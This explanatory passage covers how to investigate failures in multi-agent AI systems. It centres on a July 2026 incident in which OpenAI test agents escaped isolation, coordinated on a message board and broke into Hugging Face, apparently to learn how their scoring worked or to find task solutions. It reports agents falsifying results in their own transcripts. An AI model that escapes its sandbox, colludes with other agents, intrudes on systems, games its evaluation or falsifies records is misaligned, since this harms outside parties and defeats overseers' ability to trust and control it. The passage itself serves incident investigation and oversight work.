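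An investigator who enters "undetermined" on the form has to name the components that could still be at fault, say what evidence would distinguish them and explain why that evidence is missing. This makes it harder to use "undetermined" as a convenient answer that saves work, spares the team at fault or lets a company put off repairs. The finding should also lead to action. The Mars Polar Lander board had no flight data to confirm what went wrong, so it recommended that the next lander transmit during its descent. After an undetermined refund error, the equivalent is to record the messages between the agents.

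### The Hugging Face break-in

A real incident in July 2026 was a much harder test of this kind of reporting. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Some escaped this isolation and found one another on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

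METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. Hugging Face had already made its own investigation. Put into the form's table of channels, the main records look like this:

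| Record | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files | What the agents told each other | Agents may have been able to alter it before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | What each agent did, and its stated reasons | Most lack a little activity, and agents had falsified parts of some |
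| Hugging Face's log of over 17,000 events | What the intruders did on its systems | Did not identify the model behind them |

The first two records were useful together because each held a copy of the same messages. An agent's transcript should contain the action that posted each of its messages, and the board should contain the message itself. METR used this overlap to check whether it had all the relevant transcripts.

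OpenAI first supplied an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack from the board and could trace only three to agents in this set. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and after a larger check it estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

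METR repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, and found a likely author for nearly all the rest. It concluded from this that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent of that activity, because some ended early or had gaps.

#### How METR worked out who did what

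The agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. One admitted to accidentally impersonating another. METR matched messages to transcripts and found that each name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

METR then had a language model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and matched the writers to the readers. This showed whose instructions other agents had acted on. One coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and a different agent had found the first working passwords or keys.

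METR did not blame the break-in on a single agent, which seems right. It could be the agent that started the main board, the one that found the credentials or the one that first got into Hugging Face's servers, depending on which step counts as decisive. Describing the sequence of events is more useful than choosing one agent.

OpenAI's own technical report instead divides the incident by model. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for the main chain of the break-in. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also publicly available, played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and reading some private data. METR's estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of the research model supports this account, but both organisations relied on OpenAI's data.

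#### What METR could not establish

A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down but does not know why. It also could not tell whether the agents would have reached their goal of cheating on their assigned tasks.

The records may also be unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the apparent result of one of its own actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. In the refund example, evidence could at worst be missing because nobody had kept it, but here the agents under investigation had tried to change it.

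The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Events a few hours apart are usually in the right order, but the order of two events within the same minute is much less certain.

METR's main analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time they had. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately made a malicious code change sound innocent. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. When the analyst and the agent under investigation use the same model, they may have the same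 blind spots. Having another company's model analyze even a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

Other gaps arose because the terms of the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had responded. METR could therefore fill in the form's rows for the agents but not those for the monitoring or the staff who ran it. OpenAI covers part of this in its own report, where it says that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

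The two reports also differ in places. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July, while METR says it found two that worked, though these may be counts of different things. The difference over motive matters more. According to OpenAI, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. METR had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are right, hiding the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

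### When components belong to different companies

For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion but said that the model behind it was unknown. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own tests, and the main model was one that OpenAI had never released. This shows how a short list of possible causes can mislead by omitting the true one.

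OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. In their investigations, both companies also found the same OpenAI server name and the same account, which the agents had used on another company's service.

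The two companies could compare specific items, so neither had to accept the other's theory of the incident. Companies whose agents work together should therefore agree beforehand on whom to contact and which identifiers to keep. In the refund system, the identifier to keep is the run identifier in the payment reference.

#### A supplier reporting on its own fault

The company that owns a component often has the best evidence about it and the strongest reason to present that evidence favourably. An investigator can allow for this by giving more weight to statements that go against the company's interest. OpenAI's admission that its staff let the test continue in June is therefore fairly convincing, while its statement that the incident did not affect customer data needs more outside support. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings.

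Letting the investigator choose which records to examine is better still. OpenAI's first set of transcripts came from a reasonable search, and there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to hide anything, but the set missed most of the activity. METR discovered this only because it could compare the transcripts with the message board.

#### Trade secrets

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could say at the top whether any of the missing material was important to its conclusions. It said that none was, apart from the redactions noted in the text. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased the others in curly brackets so that readers could tell the difference.

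This is much better than silent removal, because readers know where something is missing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement that the missing material doesn't matter. A regulator that could see the full version in confidence would be a stronger check.

Asking a narrow question sometimes avoids the problem. The refund company only needs to know whether one request contained $90 or $900, and the model supplier can answer that without sharing its whole log or revealing how its systems work.

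#### Blame

People are less likely to report a fault if the report will be used against them. ICAO says that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it recommends describing the function that failed instead of the person who failed. In its example, "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" becomes "the aircraft crossing the threshold 16 knots above Vref" (the reference speed for landing). The second version also gives the size of the error.

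IFALPA, the international federation of air line pilots' associations, thinks better wording is not enough. It argues that a section headed "causes" is often the only part the media read, and that the section makes a complicated accident look like a few easily avoided mistakes. Removing the section would have a serious drawback, though, because readers would have to work out the causes for themselves. ICAO holds that investigators should not withhold a cause merely because someone might infer blame from it.

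For the refund, "no check compared the amount with the original price" is a better description than "the agent team failed to test its work". The first also suggests what to repair.

The worry about blame can also affect outside investigators. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face the same pressure.

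The state investigating an air accident sends a draft report to the other states involved, which have 30 days to comment, or up to 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating state must then either amend the draft or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comments. Appended comments can cover only specific technical points on which the two states could not agree. Giving the supplier of a suspected agent the same right would let it publish a different reading of the evidence without letting it block the report.

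### What the reporting rules require

None of the main AI incident rules clearly requires evidence about each component. They are mostly designed so that an authority learns quickly that something serious has happened.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What it requires about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | An investigation, but no set breakdown by component |
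| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short description of the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A short description of the incident |
| OECD's common reporting framework | None, because it is voluntary | No required attribution to a component |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring or medical devices. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date therefore needs to be checked for each type of system. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

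Article 73 comes closest to protecting the evidence needed to identify which component failed. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the refund case, this would stop an engineer from correcting the orchestrator's prompt before anyone had saved the faulty version.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of the most advanced models, so a company that only uses such a model to issue refunds would normally have no duty under either. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check before any incident whether a company keeps separate records for its components.

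*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for agents. It sorts the factors behind an incident into those in the system, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and those in the agent's thinking, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, it recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. These categories explain why an agent went wrong, but in a system with several agents, the investigator would first have to work out which one did, so the component table would be useful to add.

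### When the deadline comes before the cause is known

A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days will often pass before anyone knows which component failed. In aviation, even a year is usually too short. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives the deadlines as 30 days for a preliminary report and as soon as possible or within 12 months for the final report. ICAO's manual cites a review of fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016, in which 25 per cent of the final reports that became public appeared within a year and 65 per cent within two.

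ICAO requires an interim statement on each anniversary of an accident until the final report is ready. METR has proposed something similar for AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face incident followed this pattern, though no rule set the timetable. Hugging Face published what it knew on 16 July, while the model was still unidentified. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July and promised a technical report in an update on 29 July. That report and METR's came out together on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in.

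A first notice should contain the observed events, the components that the evidence has already excluded and a date for the next version. It should leave the cause undetermined unless the evidence is already clear. Later versions should say what has changed and which new evidence changed it, and the earlier ones should remain available. The refund report might develop like this:

| Version | Finding | New evidence |
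|---|---|---|
| First notice, Tuesday evening | Undetermined, with the database excluded | Database log and payment statement |
| Revision, the following Monday | Undetermined, with the retrieval agent most likely at 83% | Replays |
| Revision, three weeks later | The retrieval agent, or the code that passes on its messages | The supplier's log shows that the orchestrator received $900 |

The last version of the report corrects nothing in the first, because the company had not guessed which component failed. If it had blamed the orchestrator on Tuesday because of the orchestrator's new prompt, it would have had to retract that claim three weeks later, and by then it might have tried to fix the wrong component.

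An operator can protect a system while the cause of a failure is still unknown. ICAO expects investigators to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an investigation. On Tuesday evening, the company could already have added a check that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, which would stop this error whichever component had caused it.
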